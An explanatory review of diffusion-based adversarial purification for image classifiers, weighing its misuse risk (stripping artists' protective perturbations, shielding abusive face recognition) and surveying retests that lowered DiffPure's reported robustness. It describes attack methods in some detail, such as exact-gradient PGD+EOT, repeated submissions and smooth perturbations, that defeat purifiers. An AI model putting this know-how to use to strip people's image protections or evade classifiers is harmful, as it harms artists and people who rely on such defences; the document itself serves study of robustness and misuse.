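# Dual use of adversarial-robustness defences: does purification create misuse risk?

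## What is adversarial purification, and what would it mean to misuse it?

Adversarial purification defends image classifiers against deliberately altered images. A generative model, trained to produce realistic pictures, processes each image before the classifier labels it. Ideally, this removes the alteration and leaves the subject of the picture intact. Researchers developed the technique to protect systems such as self-driving cars from attacks. But artists and private individuals also alter their own pictures to keep AI models from learning from them, and a stranger can use a purifier to try to remove those alterations too.

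### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model give a wrong output. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) took a photograph that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled "panda" with 57.7% confidence and added a pattern of changes too faint for a person to notice. GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

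Their method works out whether raising or lowering each value in the picture would increase the classifier's error, then moves every value by the same tiny amount in the direction that increases it. The perturbation is η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)), where x is the picture, y its correct label, θ the classifier's parameters and J the measure of error. In the panda case ε was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

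Goodfellow and colleagues explain that such small steps can matter because their effects add up. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and sums the results. If the perturbation follows the sign of every weight, all the changes push the sum the same way, and the total shift is ε·m·n for n input values and an average weight of size m. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the sum shifts by roughly 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and shift it by about 0.03. Adversarial perturbations are therefore very precise, but some still work after the image is printed and photographed. An introductory post by OpenAI describes research in which people printed adversarial images on ordinary paper and photographed them with a phone, and a classifier still labelled a washer as a "safe".

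The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change that an attacker may make. Researchers usually state it per pixel. A budget of 8/255, for example, lets each colour value move by at most 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Some experiments instead limit the overall size of the change across the picture. Without a budget, an attack would be meaningless, because the attacker could replace the panda with a picture of a gibbon. Any statement of robust accuracy, the share of inputs that a classifier still labels correctly under a stated attack, should also include the budget.

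### Changing the classifier or changing the input

Adversarial training, one of the two main defences, changes the classifier. Developers generate adversarial examples during training and teach the classifier to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, and the error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. When they instead trained a network on digits with randomly shifted pixels, it still mislabelled 86.2% of the adversarial digits, as one would expect if the direction of the pixel changes matters more than their size.

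Adversarial training takes several times as much computation as standard training, according to *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), because developers have to compute new adversarial examples throughout training. It also protects mainly against the kind of attack used in training. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier results for a classifier trained against attacks that change each pixel by no more than a set amount. Its robust accuracy was 49.0% under that kind of attack, but 4.8% under an attack that slightly bends the picture.

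Adversarial purification changes the input and leaves the classifier as it is. In an example from Dai and colleagues, an attack with a budget of 8/255 led a classifier to label a photograph of a cock "pomegranate", with 38.17% confidence. A smoothing filter cut the confidence in "pomegranate" to 1.79%. A generative model then restored the fine detail that the filter had blurred, and the classifier returned the correct label, "cock", with 23.51% confidence.

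Developers train the purifier separately from any classifier and without reference to any particular attack, so an operator can place it in front of an existing classifier. Nie and colleagues present this as the great advantage of the approach, and it surely is one for a company that cannot afford to retrain its models. The purifier can also be used without a classifier, because its output is an ordinary picture that anyone with the file can print, post or use to train another model. Adversarial training produces a more robust classifier, which is of no use to someone who wants a cleaned picture.

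Early purifiers used simple image processing such as JPEG compression, which according to Dai and colleagues worked only against small perturbations. In 2018 two groups turned to generative models. PixelDefend used an autoregressive model, which builds up a picture one pixel at a time, and Defense-GAN used a generative adversarial network to produce a clean picture close to the suspect one. By 2021 researchers were using score-based models, which estimate how to make a picture more typical of clean data, and applying the correction in many small, partly random steps. DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, adds random noise to the input and then removes it with a diffusion model, a generator trained to turn noise into pictures. This approach, called diffusion-based purification, has dominated the field since. Nie and colleagues compared successive generations of purifiers on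 CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, under one type of attack with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy was 9% for PixelDefend, 70.01% for the score-based method of 2021 and 81.40% for DiffPure.

### When the owner makes the change

A protective perturbation is a small change that owners, rather than attackers, make to their own image or recording so that AI models cannot learn from it, edit it or recognise it. For example, the tool Glaze is designed to protect artists against style mimicry, in which someone fine-tunes an image generator on an artist's works so that it imitates the artist's style. Fine-tuning means continuing to train a finished model on a small set of new examples, and a modest collection of downloaded pictures can be enough. Glaze disrupts the encoder of the image generator Stable Diffusion, which converts a picture into the compressed form that the generator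 works with. A person still sees the expected painting, but the encoder produces a misleading compressed version of it.

The likeness to an attack goes beyond appearances. Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, describe protective perturbations as "imperceptible adversarial noise" and define them with the mathematics of attacks. Written side by side, the two problems are:

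- attack on a classifier: choose δ to maximise J(θ, x + δ, y), with no value of δ larger than ε;
- protection against fine-tuning: choose δ to maximise min over θ of L(x + δ; θ), with no value of δ larger than η.

Here δ is the change to the picture, L is the generator's training error, and η is the owner's perturbation budget. The attacker and the owner both look for the small change that most damages a model, and the owner often uses the same search algorithms as attackers.

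The formulas differ in the "min over θ", which represents the copier adjusting the generator's parameters to fit the protected picture as well as possible. The owner therefore has to find a change that still does damage after that adjustment. The term also shows that the copier moves last. Someone who attacks a classifier can study the defence before choosing a perturbation, but an artist has to choose one before publishing the picture and cannot revise copies already downloaded. The copier, meanwhile, can wait for a better purifier. Yang and colleagues built their work around this difficulty by considering a copier who purifies the protected pictures before fine-tuning a generator on them.

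### Dual use and three kinds of harm

A method is dual-use if it serves both beneficial and harmful purposes. Calling it dual-use does not accuse its inventors of anything. For purification, the two purposes can be very closely related. For example, *Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) reports tests of one purification framework both on protected pictures and on attacks against ordinary classifiers.

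Machine-learning conferences already ask about misuse in their submission checklists. The checklist in *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) includes a question about safeguards for releases with a high risk of misuse, and the guidance for that question uses the phrase "misuse or dual-use". The paper answers that the question does not apply, partly because it releases a defensive framework. That seems reasonable for a method that retrains a model to remove backdoors, which are hidden triggers planted by an attacker, but a defence that returns a cleaned image needs a separate argument.

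A defence can do harm in at least three ways, which are worth separating because they have different victims and require different evidence.

**Stripping a protection.** Someone purifies a picture that its owner has perturbed to protect it, then does what the owner wanted to prevent, such as training a generator on it. The victim is the owner. The purifier isn't defending anything here, because no classifier need be involved. Whether this harm is real depends on how much of the perturbation survives purification, and on whether the copier could have removed it just as easily by other means.

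Purification could be misused to protect a harmful system. For example, a government might use face recognition to identify people at a protest, some of whom have found patterns that make the system misidentify them. Passing the images through a purifier first could stop those patterns from working. The purifier would be working as designed, and the harm would come from the system it protects. Adversarial training raises the same worry, because it makes a classifier more robust for whoever operates it.

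A purifier can do harm by **failing while users rely on it**, even if everyone who builds and operates it means well. An operator may trust the published robust accuracy and let the classifier make decisions that it should not make alone. Published figures can mislead because they depend heavily on the attack. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports a retest of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the budget held at 8/255. DiffPure kept a robust accuracy of 81.90%, close to the original figure, under the same type of attack that Nie and colleagues had used to compare purifiers. It kept only 47.98% under another attack, which traces more accurately how a change in the input passes through the purifier. Both attacks were adaptive, meaning that they were designed with full knowledge of the defence. An operator who had read only the first number would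 expect fewer than one in five attacked images to be misclassified, but about half are misclassified under the stronger attack.

Better engineering alone cannot be expected to resolve these harms, because reducing one may worsen another. A purifier that removes perturbations more thoroughly may leave fewer operators with false confidence, but it may also strip protections more reliably and make an abusive recognition system harder to evade.

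### The claim that purification is harmless

Some impact statements, the passages in papers about the work's effects on society, come close to saying that purification only removes malicious perturbations and therefore harms only attackers. The one in *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) presents the method as a remedy for "malicious modifications to input images" and then discusses the reliability of models in real applications. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* states that the broader impacts of the work have been considered and promises to promote responsible use of such defences, but its impact statement doesn't name any way to misuse one.

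Nie and colleagues define purification slightly differently, as the removal of adversarial perturbations with a generative model. Here "adversarial" describes a change's effect on a model, whereas "malicious" describes the intent of the person who made it. The reassuring view needs some argument linking the two. One such argument is that purification is selective, erasing an attacker's changes and leaving an owner's in place. If it erases both, a defender of the view could still argue that, in practice, few owners rely on such protections, or that anyone who wanted to remove them could already do so without a purifier. None of these arguments would address the worries about abusive recognition systems or misplaced trust, because in those cases the perturbation may indeed be an attack on the classifier, as the defence assumes.

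## Can a purifier tell a malicious perturbation from a protective one?

To erase an attacker's changes but keep an owner's, a purifier would need a step that treats the two differently. DiffPure is the natural place to look for one, because it is the standard diffusion-based purifier and was published with proofs about its behaviour.

### How DiffPure processes a picture

A single equation describes the first of DiffPure's two stages, which adds the noise:

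x(t*) = √α · x_a + √(1 − α) · z

Here x_a is the incoming picture, including any perturbation, and z is random noise, drawn separately for every colour value from a standard normal distribution. α sets the mixture, from the unchanged picture at α = 1 to pure noise at α = 0. The operator controls α by choosing t*, the time between 0 and 1 at which the noising stops. The formula is α = exp(−∫β(s)ds), where the integral runs from 0 to t* and β is the rate at which noise enters. A larger t* therefore gives a smaller α and a noisier picture.

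The second stage removes the noise in many small steps, running from t* back to 0. At each step, a neural network estimates the score, the direction of change that would make the noisy picture more typical of clean pictures with that much noise added. The algorithm moves the picture slightly in that direction and adds a little fresh noise. Nie and colleagues write the step as dx = −½β(t)[x + 2s(x, t)]dt + √β(t)·dw, with time running backwards, where s is the estimated score and dw is the fresh noise. Because both stages involve chance, purifying the same picture twice gives slightly different results.

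The score network takes two inputs, the noisy picture and the time t. It learned what ordinary pictures look like from training that included no attacks or protections. Nothing in its inputs or training represents who altered the picture or why.

Noise destroys fine local detail in a picture before it destroys the overall shapes. Adversarial perturbations are fine detail and the subject usually isn't, so a moderate t* should destroy the perturbation while leaving enough of the subject for the diffusion model to rebuild. If t* is too small, the perturbation survives, and if it is too large, the model may rebuild a convincing picture of something else. In tests on CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked pictures rose and then fell as t* increased, and the best t* differed between three types of attack. Nie and colleagues attribute the differences to the size of the perturbations, since larger ones need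 more noise to smooth them out.

### What the two theorems prove

Theorem 3.1 of the DiffPure paper concerns the noising stage. Let p be the distribution of clean pictures and q the distribution of perturbed ones, and let p_t and q_t be the same distributions after noising up to time t. Then

∂D_KL(p_t ‖ q_t)/∂t ≤ 0,

with equality only when the two distributions are identical. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily samples reveal which of two distributions they came from. It is zero when the distributions are the same. In words, clean and perturbed pictures become harder to distinguish as noise accumulates.

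The proof shows that the divergence changes at the rate −½β(t)·D_F(p_t ‖ q_t). D_F, the Fisher divergence, is the average squared difference between the scores of the two distributions. It can't be negative, so D_KL can't rise. The proof assumes that both distributions are smooth and thin out quickly at the extremes, and it uses no other fact about q. Nie and colleagues call q the adversarial distribution, but the proof also holds if q is the distribution of paintings protected with Glaze, or of photographs with a little film grain. It holds even if p is the distribution of panda pictures and q is the distribution of gibbon pictures, which is why too much noise ruins a picture. The noise that merges attacked pandas with clean pandas eventually merges pandas with gibbons as well.

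The denoising stage cannot undo this merging. Applying the same procedure to two sets of pictures never makes them easier to distinguish, a standard result in information theory called the data-processing inequality. Clean and protected pictures are therefore at least as hard to tell apart after purification as they were after noising.

Theorem 3.2 bounds the distance between the purified picture x̂ and the clean original x. Suppose that the score network's output never exceeds a length of S/2. Then, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

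‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + √(e^(2γ) − 1) · C + γ · S.

The bars denote ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and δ is the perturbation. γ is half the integral of β up to t*, so it grows with the amount of noise. C equals √(2d + 4√(d·log(1/ρ)) + 4·log(1/ρ)), where d is the number of colour values in the picture. The distance between the purified picture and the original is therefore at most the size of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with t*. As in Theorem 3.1, the result doesn't depend on where the perturbation came from, and δ affects this bound only through its size.

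Theorem 3.2 limits the damage that purification can do to a picture, but it doesn't guarantee that purification restores the original. The bound includes the term ‖δ‖, which doesn't shrink as t* grows, so the bound is smallest at t* = 0, when there is no purification at all. In the proof, undoing the scaling of the first stage brings the perturbation back to its full size. Any real removal has to come from the score network, and the proof limits the size of that network's contribution but not its direction.

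### A worked example

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. Diffusion models commonly put these values on a scale from −1 to 1, so a budget of 8/255 of the brightness range becomes 16/255, or about 0.063. If a perturbation δ uses the whole budget at every value, ‖δ‖² = 3,072 × (16/255)² ≈ 12.1, and its length ‖δ‖ is about 3.5.

Noising the clean picture x produces a bell-shaped distribution centred on √α·x. Noising the perturbed picture produces one of the same width, centred on √α·(x + δ). For two such distributions the divergence is the squared distance between the centres, divided by twice the variance of the noise:

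D_KL = α‖δ‖² / (2(1 − α)).

The table gives the result for two values of t* under the usual noise schedule, in which β rises linearly from 0.1 to 20. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.1 on CIFAR-10 against attacks with this budget, and t* = 0.3 to illustrate the method on photographs of faces.

| t* | α | Perturbation left in each value | Typical noise in each value | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
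| 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.059 | 0.32 | 52.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.396 | 0.040 | 0.78 | 4.0 |

The formula depends on the size of δ but not on its direction. An attack, a protection and a random perturbation with the same ‖δ‖ therefore all give 52.3 at t* = 0.1 and 4.0 at t* = 0.3, although the random one would hardly affect a classifier. The noise would mask a smaller perturbation sooner than a larger one, whether it was an attack or a protection.

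The figures also show how much of a perturbation can remain after noising. Suppose an observer has both the clean and the perturbed picture and must decide which one a noised copy came from. At a divergence of 52.3, the best possible guess would be wrong about once in six million tries. At 4.0, it would be wrong about 8% of the time. The noise at t* = 0.1 is more than five times as large as the perturbation in any single value, but the perturbation is spread across 3,072 values, and the observer can combine the evidence from all of them. A real purifier doesn't have the clean original, so these error rates don't predict how much of the perturbation will survive denoising. They do show that a great deal of it can remain even when the divergence falls, which is all that Theorem 3.1 guarantees.

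Experiments suggest the same. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested two purifiers against simulated attackers who knew the exact random numbers each purifier would draw. One purifier uses randomness only when adding noise, and the other also uses it when removing noise. When attackers knew the random numbers for the noising stage, the first purifier lost nearly all its resistance, but the second kept a significant part until attackers knew the random numbers for both stages. If the noising stage were the main protection, both should have lost similar amounts of resistance. Liu and colleagues conclude that these defences work mainly because randomness keeps attackers from finding the most effective perturbation, and that their ability to purify perturbations "can be weak". On this account, whether a perturbation survives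 depends partly on how much its maker knew about the purifier, so an attacker and an artist with the same knowledge would be in the same position.

The same example shows how loose the bound in Theorem 3.2 is. With a failure probability ρ of 5%, the term √(e^(2γ) − 1)·C is about 27.5 at t* = 0.1, roughly eight times the length of the perturbation. At t* = 0.3 it is about 100. Two images of this size can be at most 111 apart on the −1 to 1 scale, so almost any output would satisfy the bound at that noise level.

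### Does purification only remove things?

The claim that purification only removes malicious perturbations combines two separate claims, that purification removes perturbations and leaves everything else unchanged, and that the perturbations it removes are malicious.

The equations imply that DiffPure also changes images that carry no perturbation. When δ is zero, it still adds noise and rebuilds the picture as a plausible one close to the original, which lowers accuracy on clean inputs. Nie and colleagues found that this accuracy fell steadily as t* increased. On CIFAR-10 it fell from 91.03% at t* = 0.075 to 89.02% at t* = 0.1, whereas an earlier purifier that offered far less protection had kept 95.00%. Liu and colleagues measured between 85.94% and 91.80% for four diffusion-based purifiers on the same dataset.

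Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make a more direct comparison in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. They started with unattacked photographs, all of which a classifier labelled correctly. Placing DiffPure in front of the classifier lowered its accuracy on those same photographs to 95.2%. Across the eight purifiers they tested, accuracy ranged from 87.0% to 97.8%.

Accuracy probably understates how much a purifier changes an image. Wang and colleagues also mapped the differences between a clean photograph and its purified versions. Diffusion-based purifiers made stronger and more structured changes than blurring or JPEG compression did, yet they reduced accuracy less. A change affects accuracy only if it alters the classifier's label. An illustrator may care about line, grain and brushwork, which could all change without altering the label. This matters for misuse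 too, because a copier who wants the artist's style also gets an altered version of it.

The same mechanism that cleans a picture also alters it. Zhang, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization*, studied a purifier that repeatedly adjusts a picture towards what a diffusion model treats as typical. When nothing tied the result to the input, the picture gradually lost its content, and after enough steps accuracy fell on both clean and attacked pictures. They had to add a term that keeps the purified picture consistent with the original. A purifier of this sort can remove anything unusual about a picture, including the distinctive style that often makes an artist's work worth imitating.

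Even saying that a purifier "removes" a perturbation is somewhat too strong. Wang and colleagues made small random changes to pictures, raising some values and lowering others, and recorded how the purified output responded at each location. If a purifier had removed a change completely, the output there would have matched the output for the unaltered picture. This happened at relatively few locations. At many more, the output shifted in the same direction whether the input value had gone up or down, so the purifier had smoothed the change without reversing it. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from reading maps without percentages and from random changes instead of real attacks. Liu, Lian and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Adversarial Purification of Information Masking* that some of the perturbation can persist after purification and that the purified picture may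 even contain more noise than the attacked one.

These failings matter mostly to people who rely on purification as a defence, and don't by themselves make a purifier dangerous to anyone else. The main question for owners of protected pictures is whether a purifier can tell malicious perturbations from protective ones.

### Where intent could enter

Zhang and colleagues set out purification as a problem of inference, which makes it possible to say exactly where intent would have to come in. Given an altered picture x_a, the purifier looks for the most probable original x, using

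p(x | x_a) ∝ p(x) · p(x_a | x).

The factor p(x) measures how typical x is as a clean picture, and a diffusion model supplies it. The factor p(x_a | x) measures how likely x is to be altered into x_a, so any difference between how attackers and owners alter pictures belongs there. A purifier with a good model of both factors might undo an attack and restore the picture with its protection still in place.

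Existing methods barely model this factor. Zhang and colleagues write that they have "no information" about it. They drop it in the simplest version of their method and elsewhere replace it with a general requirement that the result stay close to the input. DiffPure's equations have no term for it.

DiffPure removes perturbations according to their size and form. Nie and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that it cannot defend against corruptions that affect a picture's colours. It may therefore leave a malicious colour shift in place and remove a fine texture that the photographer wanted.

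Even a better purifier could not determine from the pixels alone whether a perturbation is malicious, because that depends on who is searching and why. Suppose that a woman alters her portrait so that a stalker cannot find her with a face-search service, and a man under investigation for fraud uses the same software on his own portrait so that an identity check will not recognise him. The two perturbations may have the same size, structure and effect on a recognition system. The woman's portrait is protected from her point of view, but it is an adversarial example to whoever runs the recognition system. The same file could be used in the stalker's search or in a legitimate identity check, and no calculation on its pixels can distinguish the two uses.

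This argument rules out a perfect test for malice, but an imperfect one could still be useful. People who want to protect paintings tend to use particular tools, which may leave recognisable traces.

### Could a detector separate the two?

There is good evidence that protective tools leave traces. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma (2025) examined nine artworks in four versions each: clean, protected with Glaze, protected with Nightshade, and protected with both. Nightshade alters pictures so that a generator trained on them learns to link a word with the wrong thing, such as "dog" with pictures of cats. The researchers passed all 36 pictures through LightShed, a neural network that estimates the perturbation in a picture, and examined its internal responses. They also analysed the perturbation patterns directly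 in a separate set of 42 pictures.

The perturbations were regular and closely tied to the content of each picture. LightShed's internal representations grouped pictures mainly by subject, with smaller differences within each group depending on the protection. Applying both tools made the pattern easier to detect, so a second layer of protection did not hide the first.

So a detector can distinguish a protected picture from a clean one, at least for these tools. Whether it can distinguish a protective perturbation from a malicious one remains an open question, and the comparison by Martin and colleagues did not include attacks on classifiers. There is some reason for optimism, since Glaze targets the encoder of an image generator while an ordinary attack targets a classifier, and perturbations designed for different models may well look different. But owners and attackers often use the same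 search algorithms, and Martin and colleagues describe protection, purification and detection as processes that do not observe one another's "internal intent". At best, a detector could identify which tool someone had used and infer the purpose from that.

If a detector reliably told the two kinds of perturbation apart in tests, a purifier could use it to skip any picture that appeared to be protected. But attackers could then make their perturbations resemble Glaze's output and pass through untouched, and an operator worried about security would be unlikely to leave that gap open for long. A copier could also use the detector to find which downloaded pictures need cleaning. LightShed already detects protective perturbations and removes them by subtracting its estimate of the perturbation. A detector would therefore let a well-meaning operator respect protections, but it would not give anyone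 else a reason to do so.

### The reply from deployment

The best defence of the original claim drops the idea that purifiers are selective and relies instead on how people use them. In the design by Nie and colleagues, the purified picture goes straight to a classifier. Suppose a website purifies every uploaded picture, checks the result for prohibited content with a classifier, and then deletes the purified copy. If an artist uploads a painting protected with Glaze, the purifier may well weaken the protection in that temporary copy. But nobody trains a generator on the copy, and the painting on the website keeps its protection. Losing fine detail in the copy does no harm beyond the occasional wrong label.

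In such a system, purification removes some protective perturbations without hurting the people who made them. This addresses the worry about stripped protections, and most designers of purifiers probably have this use in mind.

It holds only if the operator discards the purified pictures and the protection was never meant to stop the classifier. A company that deletes the pictures now could later keep them as training data without changing the purifier. If the woman in the earlier example altered her portrait to avoid face recognition, a purifier in front of the face-search service can defeat her protection during the search, and deleting the purified copy afterwards doesn't help her.

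These conditions describe a particular deployment, but researchers usually publish a method, and anyone who obtains it can keep the purified pictures. The original claim therefore holds only in a much narrower form. A purifier does not meaningfully remove anyone's protection if its operator uses it only in front of a classifier that the pictures' owners were not trying to evade, and discards the results.

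## How well does purification do its defensive job?

The case for publishing purifiers rests on the attacks they stop. Researchers measure this benefit as robust accuracy, which for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 has ranged from about 82% down to 3% in tests of nearly the same purifier against different attacks.

### Why purifiers are hard to test

Someone searching for an adversarial example needs the gradient, which shows how each small change to the picture would affect the classifier's error. If a purifier stands in front of the classifier, the gradient has to account for what the purifier does to each change. The usual adaptive attack, PGD+EOT, repeats one step many times:

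x ← Π[x + a · sign(g)], with g = (1/N) · Σ ∇ₓJ(f(P(x, zₙ)), y).

Here P is the purifier, f the classifier, and zₙ the random numbers drawn in the n-th of N purifications. The step size is a, and Π trims any change that exceeds the perturbation budget. PGD (projected gradient descent) is the repeated step. EOT (expectation over transformation) is the averaging, which the attacker needs because a gradient from a single purification partly reflects noise that the next purification won't repeat.

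To calculate g exactly, the attacker has to trace every change back through the whole purifier. DiffPure runs a large neural network dozens of times in a row, and standard software stores the intermediate results of every run. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, point out that this often takes more memory than is practical, so testers relied on shortcuts.

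The crudest shortcut, BPDA, calculates the gradient as if the purifier returned its input unchanged. This works fairly well against blurring or JPEG compression, but Wang and colleagues explain that it fails against diffusion-based purifiers because they alter pictures much more. Nie and colleagues used a better shortcut, the adjoint method, for DiffPure, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim proposed a surrogate that removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the calculation fits in memory. Testers can also store only the pictures between steps and recompute everything else. This is exact in principle but slow.

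When an attack fails because its gradient is poor, the classifier keeps its correct labels, just as it would if the purifier had removed the perturbation. Robust accuracy under any particular attack is therefore only an upper limit on robust accuracy under the best possible attack.

### DiffPure under stronger attacks

Several groups have retested DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the original budget of 8/255. *ADBM* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2024) used exact gradients, 200 steps and 20 purifications per step. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) corrected errors in earlier gradient code. The table also includes AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and the attack from *DiffAttack* (2023), which is designed to disturb the intermediate images as well as the final label.

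| Source of the result | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, original claim | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 71.29% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD+EOT, adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | PGD+EOT, surrogate gradients | 46.84% |
| Li and colleagues | PGD+EOT, exact gradients | 45.83% |
| *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* | BPDA with averaging | 81.90% |
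| Same paper | AutoAttack | 66.73% |
| Same paper | DiffAttack | 47.16% |
| Kassis and colleagues | AutoAttack, corrected gradients | 48.05% |

Lee and Kim's two results make the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the gradient method, which accounts for a difference of more than 27 percentage points. Li and colleagues found that doubling the number of steps or purifications did not make their attack more successful. The tests used classifiers of different sizes, which can shift a result by about four points, far too little to explain the gap between the older and newer figures.

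Lee and Kim recommended PGD+EOT over AutoAttack for testing purifiers because DiffPure kept 63.60% accuracy under AutoAttack in their tests. Kassis and colleagues' result suggests that faulty gradients caused much of AutoAttack's apparent weakness. With corrected gradients, AutoAttack did about as well as PGD+EOT, using only ten steps.

Guided diffusion purification, a relative of DiffPure that steers the denoising to keep the result close to the input, fared worse. In Lee and Kim's tests, its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% with surrogate gradients. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of more detailed photographs, testers usually halve the budget to 4/255. Under PGD+EOT at that budget, *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports robust accuracy of 30.34% for DiffPure and 0.39% for guided purification, although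 guided purification was more accurate on clean pictures. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026), in *NADD*, offer a plausible explanation: steering the result towards an adversarial input can rebuild the perturbation. The collapse may not be universal, since Kassis and colleagues measured 20.70% for guided purification on ImageNet with a different classifier, in what was in some respects a stricter test.

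The most extreme correction was to MimicDiffusion, a purifier that builds its output from pure noise and uses the input only as guidance. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92.67%. Kassis and colleagues found that the original test had not traced gradients through the guidance, which was the only route from the input to the output. When they included that route and counted an attack as successful if any of 128 purifications led to an error, robust accuracy fell to 2.73%. The stricter counting explains part of that drop, but even when they used the most common label across the purified copies, robust accuracy was only 25.78%, lower than DiffPure's in a similar test.

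### Repeated attempts and smoother perturbations

Most of these tests purify the finished adversarial example once and record the label. But the noise differs each time, so an attacker who fails can submit the same picture again. If one purification has a 10% chance of producing an error, ten attempts have about a 65% chance of producing at least one. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) therefore argued in *DiffHammer* that single tests understate the risk. A login system can block someone after ten failures, but a spam filter usually can't stop a sender from trying again.

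Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of ten purifications led to an error at any stage of the search. Under this criterion, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 17.19%. Taking the majority label from ten purified copies instead raised it to 39.45%, but required about ten times as much computation per decision.

Wang, Fu and colleagues also argued that averaging gradients over every purification can mislead an attack, and that the attack should concentrate on the vulnerable purifications. When Kassis and colleagues tested this idea with corrected gradients, it changed the result against DiffPure with majority voting by three pictures out of 256, and it made the attack on guided purification less effective. Correct gradients seem to matter more than specialised search strategies, at least for these two purifiers.

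Smoother perturbations did more damage. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels independently, and DiffPure's noise can mask such fine changes. Kassis and colleagues adapted an attack on image watermarks to make changes that spread across neighbouring pixels. DiffPure's robust accuracy fell to about 3% on CIFAR-10, even with a majority vote over 128 copies, and to zero on ImageNet. The attack keeps its changes inconspicuous with a measure of perceived similarity rather than a fixed limit per pixel, so the 3% isn't directly comparable with results at 8/255. The result is still serious for an operator, because a real attacker has no reason to keep to a per-pixel limit.

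Kassis and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect such failures. DiffPure relies on its score network to move an image back towards ordinary clean ones, but that network makes errors that can be exploited. An attacker can't change the network's weights, but can choose an input that causes these errors at each step. Following the exact gradient leads the attacker to such inputs automatically, because that gradient is computed through the score network as well as the classifier.

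### The best results of 2026

*AMRM-Pure* (Dou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 93.11% on clean pictures and 62.13% under PGD+EOT, compared with 42.20% for DiffPure under the same attack. The purifier hides patches of a picture, reconstructs them from the visible ones, and adjusts the picture to reduce the reconstruction error. This assumes that adversarial perturbations disrupt the relations between patches. The best version also learns from a classifier's errors, so it loses some of the independence that makes purifiers easy to add to an existing system.

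Dou and colleagues present this version as more robust than adversarial training, but that depends on which attack each defence faces. For each dataset, the table compares it with the strongest adversarially trained classifier they included, all at 8/255. CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but harder, and SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Adversarial training, AutoAttack | Purifier, AutoAttack | Purifier, PGD+EOT |
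|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 63.35% | 75.83% | 62.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 35.65% | 40.13% | 29.91% |
| SVHN | 61.85% | 66.12% | 55.90% |

The purifier scores higher than adversarial training in all three comparisons under AutoAttack. But Dou and colleagues note that AutoAttack tends to overstate the robustness of diffusion models, whereas Li and colleagues describe it as the strongest attack on adversarially trained classifiers. If each defence faces the attack best suited to breaking it, adversarial training scores higher in all three, though only narrowly on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training also used a million extra training images, so the comparison doesn't settle which approach is better in general. It does weaken the claim that purification has overtaken adversarial training against known types of attack.

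Other results from 2026 need similar care. In each case the purifier's designers ran the tests themselves, as the designers of DiffPure and MimicDiffusion had done. Nguyen and colleagues claim a record 44.23% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255, also under AutoAttack. *PurSAMERE* (2026) reports 67.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack without randomness, though clean accuracy drops to 84.6%. This is encouraging because Liu and colleagues had found that older purifiers depended on randomness to evade attacks. However, the attack belongs to the BPDA family, whose approximate gradients had made DiffPure look much stronger than it was. *TARO* (2026) addresses the smooth perturbations from *DiffBreak*. A DiffPure variant kept 0.0% robust accuracy against them, while the new purifier remained substantially more robust.

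### What purification still offers

Li and colleagues argue that not having to retrain the classifier matters most for very large models, for which adversarial training may take too much compute. Their purifier needed extra training with a classifier, for about a tenth of the steps used to train the original diffusion model, but it then worked with other classifiers at comparable robust accuracy.

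Purifiers also cope better with some attacks that their designers did not plan for. Li and colleagues took classifiers trained against attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and tested them against attacks with other limits. One of these limited only the sum of all changes, which lets an attacker alter a few pixels heavily. The strongest adversarially trained classifier's accuracy fell from 70.72% under the familiar attack to 8.48% under this one. DiffPure's accuracy was 42.2% under the familiar attack and 44.3% under the new one, and the purifier from *ADBM* scored 47.7% and 49.6%. This is probably the best argument for purification as a defence, although the smooth perturbations from *DiffBreak* were also unforeseen and DiffPure failed almost completely against them.

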